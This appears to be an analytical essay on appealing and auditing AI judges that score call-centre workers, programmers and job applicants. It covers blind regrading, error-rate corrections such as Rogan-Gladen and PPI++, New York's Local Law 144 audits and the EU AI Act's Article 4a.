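Even if appeals corrected every false fail, all 40 false passes would remain, because no handler has a reason to contest an undeserved pass. The recorded pass rate would then be higher than the true one. To find the false passes, the employer has to check random blind samples of passed calls.

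People may accept a wrong score because they don't know about it, can't see the reason for it or don't want to annoy their manager. Often an appeal isn't worth the trouble. The call handler in Lyon averaged 78 and needed 80 for her bonus. Suppose she took 200 calls, and the judge failed her on a five-point condolences question in 100 of them. Winning an appeal over one call would raise her average by 0.025 points, so she would have to win 80 to get the bonus. A reviewer would need about 27 hours to listen to those calls.

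The share of appeals that succeed is also hard to interpret. A low share could mean that the scores are sound or that managers confirm whatever the judge decided. Suppose workers bring 100 justified appeals, half about simple slips and half about mistakes that require an understanding of the rules. If reviewers caught 82 per cent of the first kind and 31 per cent of the second, the rates that Beck and colleagues found, only about 57 appeals would succeed, and the firm might dismiss the other 43 as groundless. Real reviewers should do better, because they would know from the appeal where to look. A high share might mean that the judge is poor, or only that workers appeal just the obvious mistakes.

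### An appeal that could work

The process should start before anyone complains. Each month's score should come with a list of the questions the handler failed and, for each one, either the transcript extract behind the verdict or a note that the judge found no relevant passage. She can then spot many mistakes in seconds. If the judge found no identity check but the transcript shows her asking for a date of birth, that nearly settles the dispute.

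Specific reasons for a score also help people whose scores are right. Wang and colleagues gave 20 testers AI feedback listing what their reports lacked, such as functions they hadn't tested. After revision, average coverage rose from 75 to 96 per cent in one group and from 93 to 99 in the other. The same AI system measured the gains, so they may partly reflect testers learning to meet its criteria. Of the 17 who answered a questionnaire, 12 found the suggestions specific enough to act on, but some said parts of the feedback conflicted with their own understanding, and in a workplace they would need a way to appeal.

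Someone outside the handler's management should then regrade the call from the recording, without seeing the judge's verdict or the handler's past scores. The employer should mix in calls that nobody has appealed, because a reviewer who receives only appealed calls will know that the judge failed them all. After recording an answer, the reviewer can read the judge's extract and the handler's argument, and change the answer if they give a reason. For a subjective question, two reviewers should grade separately. If they disagree, the handler should get the point.

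Regrading can't correct a bad rubric, so the appeal form should also let a handler argue that the question was wrong for that call. The firm should send these appeals to someone who can change the rubric.

The firm should set a deadline for deciding appeals before it calculates pay. Two weeks, EU law's limit for platforms, seems reasonable for an employer too. If the firm misses the deadline, it should pay the disputed amount. It should keep the recording and the judge's records until the appeal is over. It should also promise not to lower any other marks on the call, because otherwise few people will risk an appeal.

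After a successful appeal, the firm should look for similar cases. For the Lyon handler, a reviewer could start by checking a random 20 of the 100 calls that failed on condolences. If the judge was wrong about most of them, the firm should regrade the other 80, along with colleagues' calls that failed the same question, even if those colleagues never appealed.

The choice of remedy can decide whether she gets the bonus. If the judge overlooked condolences she offered in all 100 calls, restoring the points raises her average to 80.5. If the firm instead removes the question because it was a bad one, she has 75.5 points out of 95, or 79.5 per cent, and still misses the bonus. The firm would then have to reconsider the threshold, because it chose 80 for a rubric that included the question.

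Appeals over code can be simpler because the programmer can run the program on the input where the judge reported a failure and show the result. An employer should therefore require the judge to include that input in its report.

Applicants are in a much weaker position because they rarely know why they were rejected, and by the time they win an appeal, someone else may have the job. To correct a wrong score in time, a recruiter would need to grade the application blind before the firm sends the rejection, at least for people near the cut-off.

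## How to audit a judge against what the employer values

An audit checks whether the judge rewards the work the employer wants and whether it makes more mistakes about some people than others. It examines the scores as a whole, whereas appeals correct only the scores that somebody contests. The six steps below begin with the rubric, because measuring how faithfully a judge applies a rubric is of little use if the firm's managers would reject that rubric.

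### Step 1: Find out what managers value

Have several managers listen to 60 calls and rank them from best to worst, without seeing the rubric or the judge's scores. Other people then answer the rubric's questions about the same calls. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the managers' ranking from those answers:

rankᵢ = w₀ + w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + … + eᵢ

Here rankᵢ is call i's place in the ranking, with higher numbers for better calls, and xᵢ₁ is its mark on the first item. The weight w₁ measures how much that item affects the managers' ranking, and eᵢ is the part of the ranking that the items don't explain. Psychologists call this method policy capturing, because it recovers the policy people follow when they judge, which may differ from the one they describe.

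Suppose the regression gives weights of 3 for solving the problem, 1 for warmth and 0 for set phrases, but the rubric counts all three equally. If the regression weights are used as f in the earlier model of distorted scores, the best bonus based on this rubric would achieve 4²/(10 × 3), or 53 per cent, of what one based on a perfect rubric could. The weights are only estimates, but a gap that wide is a good reason to rewrite the rubric before testing anything else.

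The unexplained part is just as useful. If managers rank the call with the crying widow near the top but it ranks near the bottom under the weights, the rubric probably lacks an item, and the managers can say what they heard in that call.

Sixty calls are too few to estimate 50 separate weights, so the employer has to combine the items into about five groups. It should also include some curt calls that solved the problem and some warm ones that didn't, because if warmth and success always occur together, a regression can't show which one the managers care about. The employer should also run a separate regression for each manager, since an average can hide a disagreement between sales and compliance.

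Policy capturing can't show that the managers are right. If none of them knows inheritance law, correct advice may get a weight near zero.

*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of AI help-desk chats, came close to this test. Trained annotators answered eight questions about a conversation, such as how natural and concise it was, and then rated how satisfied the user would be. A statistical model given a person's eight answers predicted that person's overall rating with a correlation of 0.63. Squaring that gives about 0.4, so eight sensible questions accounted for roughly two-fifths of the variation in overall ratings. Some of the rest comes from people being inconsistent, but a rubric for calls from bereaved clients could easily leave out as much.

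### Step 2: Have people grade a random sample blind

People then grade a random sample of work with the same rubric, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Comparing their grades with the judge's gives its sensitivity, the share of good work it passes, and its specificity, the share of failing work it fails. A judge with a sensitivity of 95 per cent wrongly fails 5 per cent of good work.

Blind grading is slow. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' calls, reviewers took about 24 to 36 minutes per conversation. At half an hour each, 400 calls would take 200 hours, or 400 hours if two people grade each call. Answering a short list of yes-or-no questions should be faster.

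The second grader is worth having, at least for part of the sample. On one set of telecoms conversations, three reviewers counted how many turns the AI agent needed to recover from a speech-recognition error, and their averages were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. An employer whose graders disagree this much on a question should rewrite or drop it rather than blame the judge. But all three reviewers gave the telecoms agents much higher safety scores than the AI judges did, so the judges probably missed something there.

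An employer may want to check more of the judge's fails than a random sample would contain, because fails are rare and cost people money, but it then has to weight the results. In the earlier example of 1,000 identity checks, the judge passed 850 calls and failed 150. Suppose reviewers check 100 of each and find that 95 of the passed calls and 60 of the failed calls were good. Adding these up without weights gives a sensitivity of 95/155, or 61 per cent. But each checked pass represents 8.5 calls and each checked fail only 1.5, and applying those weights gives the correct sensitivity of 90 per cent.

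Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a rule for deciding whether a judge is good enough to use, which error rates don't settle. At least three people grade the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside each person in turn and compares, item by item, how well that person and the judge each agree with the others. Because the judge is cheaper, it may fall slightly short of a person, by a margin that the employer sets. The judge passes if a statistical test shows that it stays within that margin for at least half of the people.

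Calderon and colleagues tested six models, each with four kinds of instructions, on ten datasets. At least one of the 24 combinations passed on nine of the datasets. That is encouraging, though one pass in 24 is not a demanding standard.

The basic test can also accept a judge that misses every failing call, if failures are rare. Suppose three supervisors all fail the same 5 of 100 calls, and the employer lets the judge be up to ten percentage points worse than a person. A judge that passed every call would agree with the supervisors on 95 calls, so the test would accept it. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for lopsided data, which an employer should use wherever failures are rare.

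*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to cases where different people grade different items, such as a call centre where supervisors divide the calls among themselves. About 100 items are often enough. Like any measure of agreement, the test can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with the human graders, and a pass means little if those graders hardly agree with one another.

An employer can also use the same human grades to adjust a judge. In LLM-Rubric, the language model gives a probability for every possible answer to nine questions, including one on overall satisfaction. A small neural network then learns to predict a particular person's answers from those probabilities. On 223 real conversations, the model's own overall ratings had a correlation of 0.14 with people's ratings, while the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.35. The model was GPT-3.5, so a current model's ratings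 would match people's more closely even before adjustment.

The study also reports that the typical error fell by more than half, to about 0.4 points on a four-point scale. When ratings vary this much, an error that small would normally mean a correlation above 0.85. The two results are therefore hard to reconcile, and the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Much of the gain came from learning individual annotators' habits. Without that, the correlation was only 0.20. An employer would therefore have to decide which annotators' habits to copy. It would also have to explain lost points to a call handler whose score was computed by a neural network from the rubric's answers. This kind of calibration seems better suited to tracking a department's quality than to setting anyone's pay.

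### Step 3: Correct the totals for the judge's errors

A judge's overall pass rate is usually wrong even when its errors are well understood. The passes it records include good work that it passed correctly and failing work that it passed by mistake:

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true pass rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

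true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the following example, two groups of call handlers do equally good work, but the judge fails one group's good calls three times as often as the other's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 80% | 80% |
| Good calls that the judge fails | 5% | 15% |
| Failing calls that the judge passes | 40% | 40% |
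| Observed pass rate | 84% | 76% |
| False fails per 1,000 calls | 40 | 120 |

Group A's observed rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84, and group B's is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.76. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of discrimination. The ratio here is 0.76/0.84, or about 0.90, so the judge satisfies the rule.

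The formula recovers the true figure of 80 per cent for both groups. For group A it gives (0.84 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.44/0.55 = 0.80, and for group B it gives (0.76 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.36/0.45 = 0.80.

This correction works only if the employer estimates error rates separately for each group. If it pooled two groups of equal size, it would find a sensitivity of 90 per cent and use it for both. The corrected rates would then be 88 and 72 per cent. That gap is twice as wide as the one in the raw scores, even though the groups are equally good.

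In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same problem in real data. Two AI models answered biology questions, and the first was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. One judge's raw verdicts put the first model 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded the true difference. Fiedler, who works at the job site Indeed, recommends reporting the judge's error rates and their uncertainty separately for each thing compared, and making weaker claims when those rates are poor or differ.

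Correction also adds noise, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

In this formula, p is the observed pass rate on n calls, θ is the corrected rate, and q₁ and q₀ are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and failing calls that people have checked. The denominator inflates the variance most. When a judge is little better than a coin toss, q₀ + q₁ − 1 is near zero, which makes the variance enormous.

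Suppose people check 200 of group B's calls, and the judge scores so many others that the first term is close to zero. The corrected pass rate is then 80 per cent, give or take 12 points. With the 200 human grades alone, the margin would be 5.5 points, so using the judge makes the estimate less precise.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on good and failing work must be right more than about 85 per cent of the time before the formula can beat human grades alone. Even at 90 per cent accuracy, the formula does better only if the true pass rate is between 17 and 83 per cent. They tested seven judges on people's preferences between chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, though one was accurate enough on an easier set.

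Prediction-powered inference makes better use of a weak judge. It starts with the judge's pass rate on everything and adds the average difference between people and judge on the checked sample:

estimate = judge's rate on all calls + (people's rate − judge's rate) on checked calls

If the judge passes 76 per cent of 10,000 calls, and on the 200 checked calls people pass 81 per cent and the judge 77, the estimate is 76 plus the 4-point difference, or 80 per cent. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's grades less weight when they are less informative. With enough data, it is never worse than using human grades alone, according to *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). The paper measures the gain as an "effective sample size", the number of human grades that would give the same precision without a judge.

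For group B, 200 checked calls would give as much information as about 243. If the judge were right on 95 per cent of both good and failing calls, the same 200 would give as much as about 750. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two methods and, as Fiedler reports, finds PPI++ more precise for pass-or-fail verdicts.

Lee and colleagues show that the older formula remains valid if the true pass rate changes after people have checked the sample, provided that the judge's error rates don't change. Prediction-powered inference needs the checked calls to resemble the rest. An employer with a fresh random sample should therefore use PPI++. One that wants to apply last spring's checks to this autumn's calls should use the older formula, if the judge and the kinds of call haven't changed.

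Neither method can correct an individual verdict. The employer may learn that group B has 120 false fails per 1,000 calls, but not which calls they are. To find out whether the judge treats the groups differently, the employer should compare their false-fail rates directly. With 200 checked calls per group, about 160 of them good, the 10-point difference between rates of 5 and 15 per cent would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The difference between the corrected pass rates would have a margin of 14 points, too wide to establish that the two groups are equally good.

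### Step 4: Compare scores with what happened later

The first three steps rely on people's opinions of the work. The fourth step is to check whether high scores correlate with good results, such as fewer repeat calls, fewer faults in the code or better job performance. Only this step can reveal a mistake that the managers, the graders and the judge all share.

In hiring, employers don't see how rejected applicants would have done in the job, which can badly distort this comparison. Suppose 400 people apply. This table splits them into four groups of 100 and shows how many in each group would do well in the job.

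| | Strong interview | Weak interview |
|---|---|---|
| High score from the judge | 90% | 60% |
| Low score from the judge | 60% | 30% |

Among all applicants, 75 per cent of high scorers and 45 per cent of low scorers would succeed, a gap of 30 points. But the firm hires everyone except applicants with both a low score and a weak interview, so it observes only the low scorers who interviewed well, and 60 per cent of them succeed. The gap in its records is therefore 15 points, and the judge looks half as useful as it is.

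The firm can't even be sure from its records alone that high scorers do better than low scorers. High scorers succeed 75 per cent of the time. The success rate for low scorers would be 30 per cent if all 100 rejected applicants would have failed, and 80 per cent if all of them would have succeeded.

The firm could hire ten of the rejected 100 at random and count each of them ten times. On average, this would give the correct figure of 45 per cent for low scorers. But if three of the ten did well, the margin of error on that 30 per cent would be nearly 30 points, so the firm would need to repeat this over several rounds of hiring. Giving a random selection of rejected applicants a paid trial task would be cheaper and reach more of them, though a day's task is a weaker test than a year in the job.

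Call centres have a milder version of the same problem. Most clients never answer a satisfaction survey, and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry. Repeat calls are better evidence because the phone system records all of them.

### Step 5: Test altered pairs

If step 3 shows that one group gets more false fails, the employer needs to know why. The counterfactual tests on altered pairs described earlier can narrow down the cause. If group B's false fails drop when its names are replaced with group A's, the judge is reacting to names.

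If they don't drop, the cause may be poor transcription of accented speech, or ways of expressing sympathy that the judge doesn't recognise. Altered pairs can't show how often any of this happens in real work, so the employer should measure error rates first.

### Step 6: After pay depends on the score, check again

A score that tracked good results before it affected pay may stop tracking them once a bonus depends on it. To test this, the employer can introduce the bonus for a randomly chosen half of the teams in January and for the rest in July, and compare how well scores track results in the two halves between those dates.

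Suppose that before the bonus, calls that scored ten points higher were followed by two fewer repeat calls per 100. In the teams that start the bonus in January, the average score then rises by ten points, but repeat calls stay at 12 per 100, the same as in the other teams. Either staff have learned to raise the score without solving more problems, or the score never measured problem-solving and was just higher on easy calls. In both cases the bonus isn't getting more problems solved, and the firm should stop paying it before July.

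Even if repeat calls fall, someone should ring a random sample of clients to ask whether the firm solved their problem, because handlers could have discouraged them from calling back. The employer should keep at least one such measure out of the bonus, so that nobody has a reason to game it.

The firm needs about 3,800 calls on each side to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 12 to 10 repeat calls per 100. Twenty handlers on each side, taking 200 calls each, would supply that in a month. In practice it would take longer, because one handler's calls tend to resemble each other and teams differ for reasons unrelated to pay. Three or four teams on each side would give a rough answer at best.

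### What New York's audits measured

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to notify candidates, have an independent auditor test the tools every year, and publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity or, for tools that give scores, the share of each group that scored above the median. Dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate gives an impact ratio. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool even if its published ratios are very low.

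This law's main weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to check whether the verdicts were right. In the example in step 3, an auditor following the law would report a ratio of 0.90 and never learn that one group had three times as many false fails. A low ratio wouldn't prove bias either, because the groups may differ in experience.

An impact ratio based on the median can also hide a gap among the top scorers. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the firm interviews only the top tenth of applicants, and that tenth includes 15 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview.

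For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for the published results and found 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. The audits covered about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. The other companies may not have broken the law. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways.

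Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The higher ratios are also doubtful, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the extreme assumption that all the unidentified applicants belonged to whichever group they were examining. On the milder assumption that the unidentified applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

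Some audits had little to do with the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a firm can publish an audit that includes no data on its own applicants. Auditors can also use invented test data if there is too little real data. At least one auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, which treats every group alike whatever the hiring tool does.

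Official enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's system for enforcing the law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department.

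The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department now has more money, more staff and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. Better enforcement would produce more audits and more honest ones, but they would still measure selection rates.

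The Civil Rights Act of 1964 sets a better test. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act's question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows, a former chair of the federal agency that enforces the Act in workplaces, warns that the Trump administration is attacking the provisions behind this test. Following the steps above would give an employer an answer to the question, which a New York audit would not.

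### Sensitive data and Article 4a

To compare error rates between groups, an employer has to know who belongs to which group. The EU's GDPR makes this difficult by giving special protection to data about ethnicity, religion, health, sexual orientation and union membership. Sex and age are not on that list, so a firm can compare groups by sex or age under the ordinary rules.

The original AI Act let only the providers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to look for bias. Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in July 2026, extends this to employers. It covers them whether or not the grader counts as high-risk, so the delay to the high-risk duties shouldn't matter. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The employer must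 also meet six conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and security is state of the art, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The employer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
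- Its records explain why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

Under the first condition, an employer that suspects bias over names should try altered pairs before collecting anyone's ethnicity, because the pairs need no information about real workers. If the employer suspects bias over accents, and recordings of volunteers don't settle the question, it has a much stronger case for using real workers' data.

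Under the deletion rule, a firm that corrects a bias in March has to delete the data, then collect it again if a new model arrives in September. The firm also can't force people to state their ethnicity, so it may have the same gaps in its data as the New York auditors. It should report how much the missing answers could change the result.

Article 4a does not require firms to look for bias. A firm does not breach the article by choosing not to collect the data needed to check whether its judge marks down one ethnic group, but it could still be liable for discrimination if a worker proves it by other means.

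### Who should do the audit

The fourth condition is a problem for outside auditors because, read literally, it bars them from seeing the sensitive data. An auditor could write the analysis, have the employer's staff run it, and receive only totals for each group. That protects workers' privacy, but the auditor has to trust the staff to use the right data. It is unclear whether a contractor working inside the firm under its instructions would count as another party.

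A software supplier knows the system best but has the most to lose from a bad result. An outside firm hired by the employer also has a reason to please the employer. Gerchick and colleagues mention one auditor that announced whether tools had "passed" various standards, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

Different people could do different parts of the audit. Managers have to do the ranking in step 1, because the firm wants to recover their priorities. For step 2, an outsider should choose the sample, and people who had no part in buying the software should grade it. Workers' representatives could add calls they think the judge got wrong, as long as the auditor reports those separately from the random sample. The representatives should also see the full results, including the error rates for each question.

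Someone should then repeat part of the audit. In New York, a second review found at least 17 potential problems where the first had found one. Regrading 50 of the checked calls would take about 25 hours and would show whether the original graders had been careful.

### One worker or the whole system

Checking one worker takes about as many calls as checking a whole department to the same precision, because the margin of error depends mainly on the number of calls checked and hardly at all on the total. The table assumes a true pass rate of 80 per cent on one question and half an hour per call.

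| What the employer wants to know | Calls to check | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| The department's pass rate, to within 5 points | 246 | 123 |
| The department's pass rate, to within 2 points | 1,537 | 769 |
| One handler's pass rate, to within 5 points | 246 | 123 |
| Each of 50 handlers' pass rates, to within 5 points | 12,300 | 6,150 |

A handler who takes 200 calls a month needs more than a month to reach 246. If the employer cares only about that month's record, and not about how good the handler is in general, about 110 of the 200 calls would be enough. Someone would still have to listen to 55 hours of calls to score one handler on one question.

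An employer can therefore audit the judge but can't afford to audit every worker's score. It also can't safely apply the department's error rates to an individual, for the same reason that it can't pool the two groups. A judge that wrongly fails 10 per cent of good calls overall may fail 25 per cent of one handler's good calls, perhaps because of an accent. The formula in step 3 would then give that handler too low a pass rate.

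For a decision about one person, it is better to check the verdicts that the decision depends on. If a handler needs five more passes for a bonus, someone can listen to the failed calls until they find five that should have passed or have heard them all. With 40 failed calls, this takes at most 20 hours, and usually much less if the judge supplies the relevant extract from each call.

A firm with six programmers or 30 applicants a year may never collect enough graded work to estimate its judge's error rates. It can use the supplier's figures, but they come from other people's work and may be based on a different rubric. The firm can still use the judge to suggest what a person should look at, while leaving the scores out of decisions on pay and hiring.
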